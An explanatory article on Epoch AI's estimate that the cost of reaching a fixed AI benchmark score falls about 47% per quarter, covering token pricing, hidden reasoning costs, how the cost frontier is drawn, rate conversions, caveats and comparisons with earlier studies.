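# The Falling Cost of Fixed AI Performance: Epoch AI's 47%-per-Quarter Finding

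## Tokens, benchmarks and rates of decline

The cost of getting an AI model to reach a given score on a test has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or roughly 13-fold per year. This estimate comes from *The plunging price of thought*, by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, which the research group Epoch AI published in September 2026. The estimate is based on five benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) in mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman posted the data and code behind it.

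Epoch AI uses the term "price of thought" for the lowest cost, at a given date, of getting a model to reach a set benchmark score. A more literal name is fixed-performance cost. To understand Epoch AI's figure, readers need to know how AI companies charge, what a benchmark score is, and how a quarterly percentage converts to a yearly multiple.

### How providers charge

Companies such as OpenAI and Google sell access to their models over the internet and charge by the token, a unit of text that is often only part of a word. Customers pay for inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers. Each provider lists a price per million tokens for input (the text the customer sends) and a higher price for output (the text the model generates). When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, according to *The Price Reversal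 Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in OpenAI's GPT-6 family, launched at $0.10 and $0.50, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026).

Real price lists have more lines than that. For its GPT-5.6 models OpenAI took 90% off the input price for text already held in a cache, and added a 25% premium for putting text there in the first place, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests and compares models. These refinements matter to large customers. For a single question the sum is simple:

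cost per question = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

The same sum gives the cost per task for any other job, but the number of output tokens is hard to predict. Most leading models now generate a long stretch of intermediate text before they answer, working through the problem and trying different approaches. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, explains that customers never see these reasoning tokens but pay for them at the output rate. In the guide's sample bill, a request with 75 input tokens produced 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were hidden reasoning and 162 were visible to the customer. The hidden part can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, depending on the problem, and a customer who sets the output cap too low can pay for the reasoning and get no answer.

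Customers can influence how many tokens a model uses before answering through a reasoning-effort setting. OpenAI's guide lists levels from "none" to "xhigh", though not every model offers all of them. In *GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 SVG reasoning-effort comparison*, the programmer Simon Willison gave several OpenAI models the same prompt to draw a pelican at each effort level. The mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra used 2,312 output tokens at low effort, for 3.5 cents, and 21,390 at maximum effort, for 32 cents, with no change in list price. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose list price was twice Terra's, drew the pelican at high effort for about 10 cents.

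### Why a lower list price can mean a higher cost

Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash the same competition mathematics problem, about the odds of winning a lottery. This is a cleaner example because both models reached the correct answer.

| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| List price per million output tokens | $14 | $3 |
| Hidden reasoning tokens | 461 | 11,749 |
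| Visible answer tokens | 562 | 586 |
| Cost of the output | 1.4 cents | 3.7 cents |

The visible answers were almost the same length. Gemini 3 Flash cost less than a quarter as much per token, but it used about twelve times as many tokens, nearly all of them hidden, so its total cost was about two and a half times as high.

Chen and colleagues compared eight models in pairs on nine sets of tasks, and in 55 of the 252 comparisons the model with the lower list price had the higher total cost. Which of two models costs less also depends on the kind of work. On a set of short factual questions, Gemini 3 Flash cost $16.50 in total and GPT-5.2 cost $68.70, roughly as their list prices would suggest. Cost varies even for a single question, since repeated runs of the same query on the same model differed by a factor of up to 9.7 in reasoning tokens.

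A price list is therefore a poor guide to how fast AI is getting cheaper. Measuring the decline requires the cost of doing a particular task to a particular standard, and benchmarks supply both the task and the standard.

### What a benchmark score is

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for marking them. On the simplest kind, a model's score is the percentage of problems it gets right. The benchmark mentioned most often in discussions of Epoch AI's finding is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at the level of a doctoral student. Because marking is mechanical, a score of 75% means three in four questions answered correctly, whether it dates from early 2025 or the middle of 2026. Equal scores do not show that two models have the same scientific knowledge, because guessing earns some marks and the models may miss different questions.

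One model can also have several scores, each with its own cost, because its reasoning-effort setting changes both. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), a study of how much hidden reasoning adds to the cost of using AI models, found that when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was moved from high to xhigh on GPQA Diamond, reasoning rose from 76.7% to 85.5% of the spending on generated tokens. Across the models and tests in the study, extra effort often raised accuracy only slightly. Finding the cheapest way to reach a given score therefore requires comparing settings as well as models.

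The best-known illustration of the price fall uses GPQA Diamond. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a short summary of the full report, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that OpenAI's o3, which they date to January 31, 2025, could score 75% on this exam for an average of $0.30 per question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question. They put the drop at 725-fold (the rounded prices give 750).

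Some of that came from a lower price per token and some, it seems, from using fewer tokens. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that OpenAI cut Luna's output price by about 80%, to $1.20 per million tokens, three weeks after launching it. Even at the reduced price, $0.0004 buys at most 333 output tokens, and fewer after any charge for reading the question. A model answering a doctoral-level science question within that budget can use very few tokens for hidden reasoning.

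### Three things "cheaper" can mean

People who say that AI is getting cheaper may have any of three quantities in mind, and the three need not move together.

The simplest measure is the list price of one model. It changes in steps when the provider resets it, and some steps are large, such as Luna's price cut in July 2026. Another measure is the price of each company's best model over time. GPT-4 cost $60 per million output tokens in 2023, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship in September 2026, cost $50 on Willison's price list. Those two prices alone would suggest little decline.

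Epoch AI measured the cost of reaching a fixed score. This cost can fall without any provider cutting its prices, because a new, cheaper model only has to match an older model's score. A price cut lowers the cost only if that model is then the cheapest one that reaches the score. As TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) points out, this is not the average price of every AI product or task. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok distinguishes between models getting smarter and a given level of intelligence getting cheaper to run. Both have been happening, but the 47% figure measures only the second.

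A user's total bill is the cost per task multiplied by the number of tasks. Suppose a firm uses a model to sort its customer emails and always switches to the cheapest adequate model. If the job stays the same and the fall in cost on benchmarks carries over to sorting emails, the firm's bill for that job drops 13-fold in a year. If the firm instead responds to lower costs by taking on work that uses 20 times as many tokens, at a price per token that has fallen 13-fold, its bill rises by about half. Total spending on AI has been rising, which is consistent with Epoch AI's finding.

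*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which builds price indices for AI services, similarly separates posted prices, quality-adjusted prices and prices per completed task. Zhu complains that market analyses usually adopt one of these without noticing which. The complaint seems fair, since an analyst needs the bill to assess AI developers' profits, but the fixed-performance cost to estimate how soon a small firm can afford what only a large one could afford last year.

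### Converting between rates

Writers on this subject express the speed of a price fall in at least four ways, which are easy to confuse.

Start with 47% per quarter. A fall of 47% leaves 53% of the cost, or 0.53. The next quarter's fall applies to what is left, so after a year the remaining share is 0.53 × 0.53 × 0.53 × 0.53, or 0.53⁴, which is about 0.079. A task that cost a dollar in January costs about 8 cents the next January. Dividing 1 by 0.079 gives 12.7, and that is the "13-fold" yearly fall after rounding. (Adding the four quarterly falls together would give 188%, which is impossible for a price.)

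The log rate is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of the price. For a 12.7-fold fall it is ln 12.7, or about 2.5, leaving off the minus sign. The halving time follows from it: ln 2 is about 0.693, and 0.693 divided by 2.54 is 0.27 of a year, or 3.3 months. In general, if a price falls by a fraction *q* each quarter:

- fold per year = 1 / (1 − *q*)⁴
- log rate = −4 × ln(1 − *q*)
- halving time in months = 12 × 0.693 / log rate

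| Fall per quarter | Cost left after a year | Fold per year | Log rate | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3% | 71% | 1.4 | 0.35 | 24 months |
| 25% | 32% | 3.2 | 1.15 | 7.2 months |
| 47% | 7.9% | 12.7 | 2.54 | 3.3 months |
| 66% | 1.3% | 75 | 4.3 | 1.9 months |

Fast rates of decline that look similar as quarterly percentages can differ greatly over a year. A fall of 47% per quarter compounds to a 13-fold annual decline, and a fall of 66% compounds to a 75-fold one.

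Roodman and Bye illustrate the pace with a $50,000 car. If its price fell as fast as the cost of fixed AI performance, the car would cost $296 after two years. A 13-fold fall each year is a 169-fold fall over two years, and $50,000 divided by 169 is $296. The car would cost about $3,850 after one year, so nearly all of the dollar decline comes in the first year, although the rate is the same in both. This is one reason to measure an exponential fall by its log rate, which stays constant when the pace does, rather than by the money saved.

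The other reason is comparison with slower technologies. Roodman and Bye write that AI's price has fallen 18 times faster than that of lithium batteries. TechSpot reports that battery prices fell about 100-fold between 1991 and 2024. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, which over 33 years gives a log rate of 0.14 per year, and AI's log rate of 2.54 is 18 times that. So "18 times faster" is a ratio of log rates, and it means that AI's cost falls about as far in one year as the cost of batteries fell in 18. Dividing the yearly multiples instead (12.7 for AI, 1.15 for batteries) would give 11, which does not correspond to a number of years.

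All these conversions assume a steady rate, but actual rates can vary a good deal around the 47% average. At 13-fold per year, a cost should fall about 47-fold in 18 months (13^1.5; the match with 47% is a coincidence). The drop from o3 to GPT-5.6 Luna was 725-fold, or about two-thirds per quarter. This famous example is much steeper than the average it is usually used to illustrate. That may be partly because costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, as Roodman and Bye found.

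## How Epoch AI measured the cost of a fixed score

For Epoch AI's measurement, Emberson and Roodman chose a benchmark score, such as 75% on GPQA Diamond, and looked for the cheapest way to reach it with any model on sale on a given date. They did the same for other scores, on five benchmarks in all, and estimated how fast the costs fell.

### The five benchmarks

TechSpot names three of the five benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, the science exam; FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI; and chess puzzles, in which a model must find the best move in a given position.

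The other two benchmarks are inferred. Roodman and Bye give one range of results for game-based puzzles and another for mathematics, which suggests at least two benchmarks of each kind. GPQA Diamond brings the total to five. The second game benchmark may be Mystery Game Puzzles, which Epoch AI runs itself. The second mathematics benchmark could be one of several tests. The most likely is OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice papers for an American high-school competition, because Epoch AI has run it on so many models. The counts below come from the data Zhu assembled for his price index.

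| Benchmark | Subject | Models with a score | One of the five? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 255 | Yes |
| OTIS Mock AIME | Mathematics | 230 | Probably |
| Chess Puzzles | Games | 153 | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | Mathematics | 108 | Possibly |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 101 | Yes |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (its hardest problems) | Mathematics | 72 | Possibly |
| Mystery Game Puzzles | Games | 47 | Probably |

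Running the tests in-house is an advantage in a study of cost, because calculating what a score cost requires knowing how many tokens the model used. Developers rarely include that number when they announce a score.

Some of these tests have become easy for the best models. By Zhu's measure, this happens when at least half of the most capable models score within five percentage points of perfect, as they did on MATH Level 5 in 2025 and OTIS Mock AIME in 2026. Researchers can no longer use such a test to tell which leading model is best, but they can still use it to measure what a score of 80% costs.

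The test must also stay the same, but FrontierMath has changed, and Epoch AI lists the old and new versions separately. A score of 30% may be harder to reach on one version than on the other, so a cost series for a fixed score has to use a single version.

### From a model's answers to a cost per question

The cost per question is the total cost of running a benchmark divided by its number of questions. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so running the whole benchmark costs about $59 at $0.30 per question and about 8 cents at $0.0004 per question.

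Most earlier studies tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that reached a given score. According to Zhu, Emberson and Roodman extended this method to the cost of completing tasks. Their approach accounts for cases like the lottery question, where Gemini 3 Flash cost more to use despite its lower price per token.

One model can appear in the data many times. Zhu says that Emberson and Roodman used the cheapest way to reach each level of performance across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. A token budget limits how much a model may write on each question. The limit matters because a model can use most of its tokens on a few hard questions.

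Suppose a model can solve 70 of 100 questions using 2,000 tokens each and another ten using 20,000 each, but can never solve the last 20. With a limit of 2,000 tokens per question, it uses 200,000 in total and scores 70%. With a limit of 20,000, it scores 80% but uses 740,000 tokens: 140,000 on the easy questions, 200,000 on the ten harder ones and 400,000 on the ones it gets wrong. At the same price per token, the second run costs 3.7 times as much. The lower limit is enough to score 70%, so a study that tested the model only at the higher limit would overstate the cost of reaching that score.

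### Drawing the cost frontier

Once every combination of model and setting has a score and a cost, Epoch AI discards any combination that another beats on both. The remaining combinations form the cost frontier. An invented example with five options shows how this works.

| Option | Score | Cost per question | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, high effort | 84% | 20 cents | Yes |
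| Older large model | 76% | 9 cents | No |
| Large model, low effort | 78% | 5 cents | No |
| Small model, maximum effort | 79% | 4 cents | Yes |
| Small model, low effort | 70% | 0.6 cents | Yes |

The small model at maximum effort is cheaper and more accurate than the older model and the large model at low effort, so neither of those two is the cheapest way to reach any given score. A customer has to pay 4 cents per question for a score of at least 75%, and 20 cents for at least 80%.

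Suppose a company launches a new model that scores 76% for 1 cent. The cost of reaching 75% falls by three-quarters that day, while the cost of reaching 80% stays at 20 cents. If the maker of the older model halves its price, neither cost changes, because 4.5 cents is still too much for that model's score.

TechSpot reports that Epoch AI tracked the cost of models scoring at least 81.25% on GPQA Diamond. Because models that exceed the required score also count, a lower score can never cost more than a higher one. As long as existing options remain available at the same price, new models can lower the measured cost of a score but not raise it.

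The real frontier has many more models than the invented one. Zhu counted the models on it between April 2025 and July 2026 in the data that Emberson and Roodman released. He found 87 models and 578 model-months, where a model-month is one model on the frontier for one month. That is an average of about 36 models a month over 16 months, each the cheapest way to reach some score on some test. The average model stayed on the frontier for at least six and a half months. The study therefore does not depend on a handful of unusually cheap products.

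Epoch AI's overall rate pools many of these score levels, though Roodman and Bye do not say how many. Public accounts give two levels for GPQA Diamond, 75% in the o3 example and 81.25% in TechSpot, which may be the same level. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that knew 75% of the answers and guessed the rest would get a quarter of its guesses right and score 75% + 6.25% = 81.25%. If Epoch AI corrected its scores for guessing in this way, a reported 75% would mean that the model answered about 81% of the questions correctly. Roodman and Bye do not mention a correction, so this is a guess from the arithmetic, but 81.25% would otherwise be an odd number to choose.

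### Faster in mathematics, slower in games

Here are the main results, from Roodman and Bye.

| | Fall per quarter | Fold per year |
|---|---|---|
| All five benchmarks | 47% | 13 |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16–19 |
| Game-based puzzles | 39–43% | 7–10 |
| When a model first reaches a score | 66% | 75 |
| Two years later | 32% | 4.7 |

Compounding widens the gap between subjects. At the slowest rate for games, a puzzle that costs a dollar to solve would cost about 2 cents two years later. At the fastest rate for mathematics, a one-dollar problem would cost about 0.3 cents. Even the slower rate is extremely fast by the standards of other products, so the claim that costs are falling rapidly does not depend on mathematics alone.

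Roodman and Bye give no separate rate for science. If the overall figure is a simple average of five benchmarks, two of them for games and two for mathematics, then the cost of a fixed score on GPQA Diamond must have fallen by about 50% per quarter, close to the rate for mathematics.

Costs moved very unevenly around these averages. TechSpot reports that costs on FrontierMath changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. The frontier method makes such a pattern likely on a hard test, because few models can reach a high score, and the cost of reaching it stays the same until one of them gets a price cut or a cheaper model reaches that score.

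The average rate of decline for a single benchmark therefore depends heavily on the chosen end date. If a cost stays flat for five quarters and falls 64-fold in the sixth, its average fall is 50% per quarter, but an analyst who stopped one quarter earlier would have reported no fall. Pooling five benchmarks reduces this problem because their sudden drops can come at different times. The problem remains if one cheap model, released near the end of the period, sets a new low cost on several benchmarks at once.

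The FrontierMath record is probably more useful for planning a budget than the 47% average. A firm that depends on one difficult task should expect long waits followed by sudden drops in cost, and it cannot predict how long each wait will last.

### Why the fall slows down

The cost of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. Roodman and Bye suggest that the company that gets there first can briefly charge extra for that level of performance, until competitors arrive and the technology improves.

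How models use tokens may also contribute. The first model to reach a score often does so at the limit of its ability, with a high reasoning setting and a large token budget, so the last few points are very expensive, as in the invented example with 100 questions. A slightly better model can reach the same score with far fewer tokens, and the cost falls sharply even if no company had been charging a premium.

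The table below shows how the slowdown affects the cost of a task that costs $100 when a model first reaches the required score. In one column, the cost falls by a steady 47% per quarter. In the other, the decline slows from the equivalent of 66% per quarter at the start to 32% after two years. Epoch AI estimated those two rates, but the linear change in the log rate between them is an assumption.

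| Months since a model first reached the score | Steady 47% per quarter | Slowing from 66% to 32% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 |
| 6 | $28 | $14 |
| 12 | $7.90 | $2.70 |
| 18 | $2.20 | $0.74 |
| 24 | $0.62 | $0.29 |

On the slowing path, a buyer who waits six months for a new capability to get cheaper saves about 86%. By the end of the second year, the decline has slowed to 32% per quarter. If it stays at that rate, the two paths reach the same price again after about 33 months, so the 47% average and the slowing path describe much the same fall over three years.

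A forecaster should therefore consider how long ago a model first reached a given score before applying the 47% rate. On the slowing path, the quarterly decline in cost falls to 47% about 15 months after that date. A 47% forecast underestimates the decline before then and overestimates it afterward.

The size of the slowdown is somewhat uncertain. Only scores that models had reached by mid-2024 have a full two-year record, and those are the easier ones. New scores are harder and come from a period when reasoning models were improving quickly. Part of the difference between 66% and 32% could reflect the kind of score, or the year a model first reached it.

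### The 725-fold example

The study's best-known result, the drop in cost from o3 to GPT-5.6 Luna, works out to about 81-fold per year. That is close to the 75-fold pace Epoch AI found for new scores, but this drop lasted a year and a half.

The age of the score explains part of this. On the slowing path in the table, a cost falls about 136-fold in its first 18 months, but the actual fall was about five times larger. OpenAI's July price cut for Luna, which reduced the price of output about five-fold, may explain the rest. The match may be a coincidence, but Epoch AI probably used the reduced price. At Luna's launch price of about $6 per million output tokens, $0.0004 would have bought fewer than 70 tokens, enough for an answer and almost no reasoning. A simpler reason is that writers who want to illustrate a fast decline tend to choose a steep one.

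The starting point also has a problem. OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper model than o3, on January 31, 2025, and the full o3 went on sale on April 16. Roodman and Bye give the January date for o3, and Tabarrok and TechSpot repeat it. The price records Zhu collected fit a January release for o3-mini, since it first appears in them in February 2025 and a new model can take a month to show up.

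The cost does not fit the idea that "o3" is a slip for "o3-mini". OpenAI launched o3-mini at $4.40 per million output tokens and o3 at $40. The comparison below leaves out the small charge for reading each question and uses Luna's reduced price of $1.20.

| | If the model was o3-mini | If the model was o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | January 31, 2025 | April 16, 2025 |
| Output tokens that $0.30 buys | 68,000 | 7,500 |
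| Fall in the price per token, to Luna | 3.7-fold | 33-fold |
| Fall in tokens per question, to Luna | about 200-fold | about 22-fold |

An average of 7,500 tokens on a multiple-choice question is believable, but 68,000 would be extraordinary, since even Gemini 3 Flash used only about 12,000 on the lottery problem. The cost therefore fits o3 even though the date fits o3-mini, so either the date or the cost is probably wrong.

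How fast the cost fell, and why, depends on which model it was. If it was o3, the fall took less than 16 months, a rate of more than 160-fold per year, and came roughly equally from a much lower price per token and the use of far fewer tokens. If it was o3-mini at $0.30, nearly all of the fall came from using fewer tokens. But o3-mini probably cost less than $0.30 per question, in which case the fall from January 2025 was smaller than 725-fold.

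These issues do little to weaken the 47% estimate, which pools many scores and dozens of models, but they are a good reason to quote the average rather than the example.

### Three measured years and an extension to 2021

Accounts of the study differ on how long the fall has lasted. Epoch AI's description of the report dates the 13-fold yearly fall from 2023. Stewart (2026), in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, also refers to the past three years, but the chart there labels the AI series 2021–26. Roodman and Bye describe a 13-fold yearly fall "over the past five years".

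Roodman and Bye call the evidence for the earlier period "coarser" and say it suggests that the rate goes back to November 2021, when OpenAI made GPT-3 generally available. TechSpot reports that Epoch AI estimated the figures before 2023 from research and extrapolated trends.

Zhu's list dates the release of GPQA Diamond to November 2023 and FrontierMath to November 2024, so nobody could have recorded the cost of a GPQA score in 2021. A researcher can run an old model on a new test and apply the model's original price, but this works only for scores the old model can reach, and GPT-3 could do very little on exams this hard.

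With the extension, a 13-fold yearly fall compounds to more than 300,000-fold over five years, compared with about 2,000-fold over three. The three-year total rests on measured costs, while the five-year total depends heavily on the coarser evidence, so 2023 is the safer starting date for any claim about the rate. The longer series is mainly useful for comparison with older technologies.

### How exact the estimate is

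Roodman and Bye describe their numbers as "reasonably representative of reality" but warn readers not to treat them as exact. They give no margin of error for the 47%, and a small error would compound over a year. The yearly fall is 11.8-fold at 46% per quarter and 13.7-fold at 48%. The spread between the benchmarks, from 7-fold to 19-fold per year, shows roughly how much the result depends on the choice of test.

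Chance is another source of error. In a single run of a 198-question exam, luck can easily move a score of 75% by two or three points, so a cheap model that usually scores 73% may reach 75% once. A frontier study is especially prone to this error because it selects the cheapest option that passes, even if that option passed by luck. The more models and settings a researcher tests, the more likely this becomes. Averaging repeated runs reduces the problem. Luck is unlikely to explain a 2,000-fold fall, but it could make an individual step look larger or earlier than it was.

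Outsiders can check the work against the released data and code. Zhu's prices per completed task so far cover only 14 of the 87 models on the frontier and 54 of the 578 model-months, and he concludes that they cannot be used to test Emberson and Roodman's result.

Models with equal scores may not have equal ability, as Epoch AI's researchers had already noted. Epoch AI's earlier essay *How persistent is the inference cost burden* put the fall at 5- to 10-fold per year and warned that the fast decline "might partly be an artifact" of using benchmarks. Many cheap models are distilled, meaning their developers trained a small model to imitate a larger one. Such models tend to do better on benchmarks than their general ability would suggest, and heavily distilled ones seem more brittle. The essay also predicted that models below some size would be too small for general work as agents, however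 developers trained them.

If that is right, a small model that matches o3 on GPQA Diamond may still do worse than o3 in ordinary scientific work. The cost of matching o3 in every respect would then have fallen by less than the cost of matching its score. Training models on the test questions would distort the result in the same direction. The five benchmarks do not show how large this effect is, because they all consist of short, self-contained problems with answers that a computer can mark.

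### The best deal and the typical bill

Emberson and Roodman measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score for someone who knows every model and setting and switches as soon as a cheaper option appears. Zhu says such studies measure an "efficiency frontier", unlike a price index, which has to cover products of every quality.

Few customers buy this way. A firm that has built its software around one model needs time to test a replacement, and it may not know that a smaller model at a different setting would be good enough. If it keeps the same model, its cost falls only when the provider cuts the price or the firm uses fewer tokens. But large customers often pay less than the list price. As Zhu points out, discounts for bulk work and long contracts are mostly private, so outsiders can't tell whether actual prices have fallen faster or slower than list prices.

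The cost of the model is also only part of the cost of using it. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary, a reader named Mira listed other costs, including repeated attempts, software to check the results and a person to approve them. She expected the full cost of finished work to fall much more slowly. Her expectation holds when a person checks every answer. If each check costs $1, a fall in the model's cost from $0.30 to $0.0004 reduces the total from $1.30 to about $1.00, a saving of 23%. When no one needs to check the answers, as in sorting a large archive by topic, the customer keeps nearly all of the saving.

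Another reader, Nils Lehr, asked whether the decline partly reflects losses, since investors have allowed AI companies to sell below cost. He expected that adding those losses back would make the curve much flatter. A constant subsidy lowers the price without changing how fast it falls, so subsidies could explain a single price cut but are a poor explanation for the whole trend. For subsidies alone to produce the trend, they would have to keep growing. A company that covered its costs in 2023 would, three years later, be charging about one two-thousandth of what it spent to produce each answer. Some of the fall may be temporary, and customers would face higher prices if investors stopped accepting losses, but most of it must come from answers that cost less to produce.

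## Other studies of the cheapest model at a fixed score

Several researchers had looked for the cheapest model that reaches a set score before Epoch AI published its 2026 report. Their estimates of how fast the cost fell range from about 3-fold to 900-fold per year. The researchers largely agree on what AI companies charged, but their rates differ because they chose different scores, dates and units of cost.

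### Tenfold per year on a general-knowledge exam

An early estimate came from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. *Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024) tracked the price of the cheapest model that could score 42% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in general knowledge. When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to the public in November 2021, it was the only model that could reach that score, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that anyone can download, reached that score for $0.06 per million tokens, a 1,000-fold fall, or 10-fold per year. For a score of 83%, which GPT-4 was the first to reach in March 2023, the price fell 62-fold in 20 months, or about 12-fold per year.

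Appenzeller took old prices from the Internet Archive, averaged the input and output prices, and considered only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. He acknowledged that other developers may have offered cheaper models, which would make the real price decline faster, and that developers may have trained their models on MMLU questions, which would make it slower.

Epoch AI's older price data show nearly the same rate of decline. The lowest price for a score of 43.9% on MMLU fell from $60 to $20 when OpenAI cut GPT-3's price in 2022, to $2 with GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023, and to 7 cents with one of Google's small Gemini models in October 2024. A line through all the record-low prices falls about 12-fold per year. This gives some support to Roodman and Bye's view that the fast decline goes back to 2021, at least for an easy exam.

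### From 9-fold to 900-fold in one study

The data come from Epoch AI's March 2025 study, *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*. It used six benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, MMLU, two sets of mathematics problems, the programming test HumanEval, and Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

Whenever a model beat all earlier ones on a benchmark, Epoch AI began tracking the price of reaching that score. It went through later models in order of release and kept each one that reached the score at a lower price than any before it. If there were at least four such prices, it fitted a straight line to their logarithms. Each price was a per-token average that weighted input three times as heavily as output, so GPT-4, at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, came to $37.50. Epoch AI left out reasoning models because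 a price per token doesn't reflect how many tokens they use.

Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year, with a median of 50-fold. The slowest declines were for scores that GPT-3.5 models had reached first. In the study's main example, the price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold per year. That score was only 33%, which is low for an exam where guessing earns 25%.

Three of the GPQA Diamond levels show how sensitive the method is. The last two rates are calculated from the fitted prices in Epoch AI's data.

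| Score | First model to reach it | Price then | Lowest price, December 2024 | Time between | Fitted fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | GPT-4 | $37.50 | $0.12 | 21 months | 40-fold |
| 50% | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 | $0.12 | 13 months | 46-fold |
| 53% | GPT-4o | $7.50 | $0.12 | 7 months | about 900-fold |

All three lines end at the same model, Microsoft's Phi 4. The difference between scores of 50% and 53% could be due to chance, since Epoch AI put the standard error of its GPQA Diamond scores at around three percentage points. Yet the rate is almost 20 times higher for 53%, mainly because that line starts six months later and leaves out a slow period.

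The rate of 900-fold per year extrapolates from seven months, during which the price of a 53% score fell 62-fold. Had that pace held for a full year, a million tokens from a model this good would have cost less than a cent by May 2025. But Epoch AI's data contain no cheaper model at that level between Phi 4 and the study's publication in March. The fitted line doesn't reflect this pause because it uses only the dates when the price reached a new low. Over the full ten months, the 62-fold fall works out to a much slower but still very fast rate of about 140-fold per year.

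Epoch AI found that the fastest declines all began after January 2024. When it dropped the earlier data, the median rate of decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold per year, and prices fell faster even for scores that models had reached before 2024. Prices therefore seem to have fallen unusually fast in 2024 for both easy and hard scores. Epoch AI warned at the time that such rates might not persist, and its much lower 2026 average suggests they did not.

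### Programming tasks

Costs for programming have also fallen quickly. WeirdML is a set of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model writes code, sees the result and tries again, up to five times. Reaching GPT-4's score cost about 60 cents per task in June 2023. By the summer of 2025, Llama 3.3 70B could match that score for 0.14 cents per task, about 430 times cheaper.

Across all score levels, the cost on WeirdML halved about every two months, a 65-fold drop per year. That figure depends on an unusual method of fitting a line to the data, which minimizes a mixture of the errors in cost and the errors in date. The standard method minimizes only the errors in cost, and a third option minimizes only the errors in date. The table gives the results for WeirdML and for Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 coding exercises in six programming languages.

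| Errors that the line minimizes | WeirdML, fall per year | Aider Polyglot, fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| In cost | 33-fold | 31-fold |
| In both | 65-fold | 365-fold |
| In date | 146-fold | 3,200-fold |

The standard fit is better here because release dates are known exactly, while costs vary widely around any trend. It also gives nearly the same rate on both benchmarks, so about 30-fold per year is a safer estimate than 65-fold. Even 30-fold may be a little high, because the data use mid-2025 prices for every model, including downloadable models that may have cost more when they were new.

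### The cost of one correct answer

A cheap model that is usually wrong may be a poor bargain. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, therefore measured the expected cost of getting one correct answer to a problem:

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt / probability that the attempt is correct

Suppose a large model costs 2 cents per attempt and is right 80% of the time, while a small one costs 0.5 cents and is right 10% of the time. The large model's cost-of-pass is 2 / 0.8, or 2.5 cents. The small model needs ten attempts on average, so its cost-of-pass is 5 cents, although each attempt costs a quarter as much. If a model never gets the answer right, its cost-of-pass is infinite. The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that the user can recognize a correct answer for free. The second assumption is realistic for code with automatic tests but not for most legal or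 medical questions.

Erol and colleagues avoided infinite costs by adding a human expert who always gets the answer right for a fee. The frontier cost of a problem is the lowest cost-of-pass among all the models and the expert, and the frontier cost of a benchmark is the average over its problems. Between May 2024 and February 2025, the frontier cost halved every 2.6 months (24.5-fold per year) on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and every 7.1 months (3.2-fold per year) on the harder AIME 2024. On easy arithmetic and tests of knowledge, it dropped sharply with the earliest models and then leveled off.

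These rates are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, because the expert's fee dominates the average. The AIME results make this clear. With GPT-4o as the only model, the average problem cost $14.01, and with OpenAI's o3-mini it cost $2.03. Both numbers fit an expert fee of $20 on a 30-problem test:

| | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Problems left to the expert | 21 | 3 |
| Expert's fees, averaged over 30 problems | $14.00 | $2.00 |
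| Model's charges, averaged over 30 problems | $0.01 | $0.03 |
| Total | $14.01 | $2.03 |

If this reconstruction is right, the average cost fell sevenfold while the amount spent on the model tripled, and nearly all of the saving came from a model solving problems that had needed a person. That saving matters a great deal to an employer, but it is weak evidence of how fast a given level of AI performance gets cheaper.

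The halving times also describe only part of the cost. Erol and colleagues fitted a curve that declines toward a floor, and measured how quickly the part above the floor halved. If the floor is above zero, the total cost falls more slowly.

### A broader index in 2026

The most recent analysis, Benjamin Dichter's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (CatalystNeuro, 2026), uses scores and measured costs per task from Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index combines nine tests and gives about a third of its weight to multi-step work, such as using software tools. Dichter found that the cost of one level of performance fell from $1.22 per task in February 2026 to $0.022 in August, a 56-fold drop in under six months. He put the drop for a given level over a full year at about 30-fold.

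Dichter, whose company writes software for neuroscientists, checked this because he wanted a model to read about 10,000 papers and determine which had reused data from a public archive. In August the job cost a little over $100. He estimated it would have cost several thousand dollars in March, and no model could have done it as well a year earlier. The comparison assumes that models with equal index scores are equally good at reading papers.

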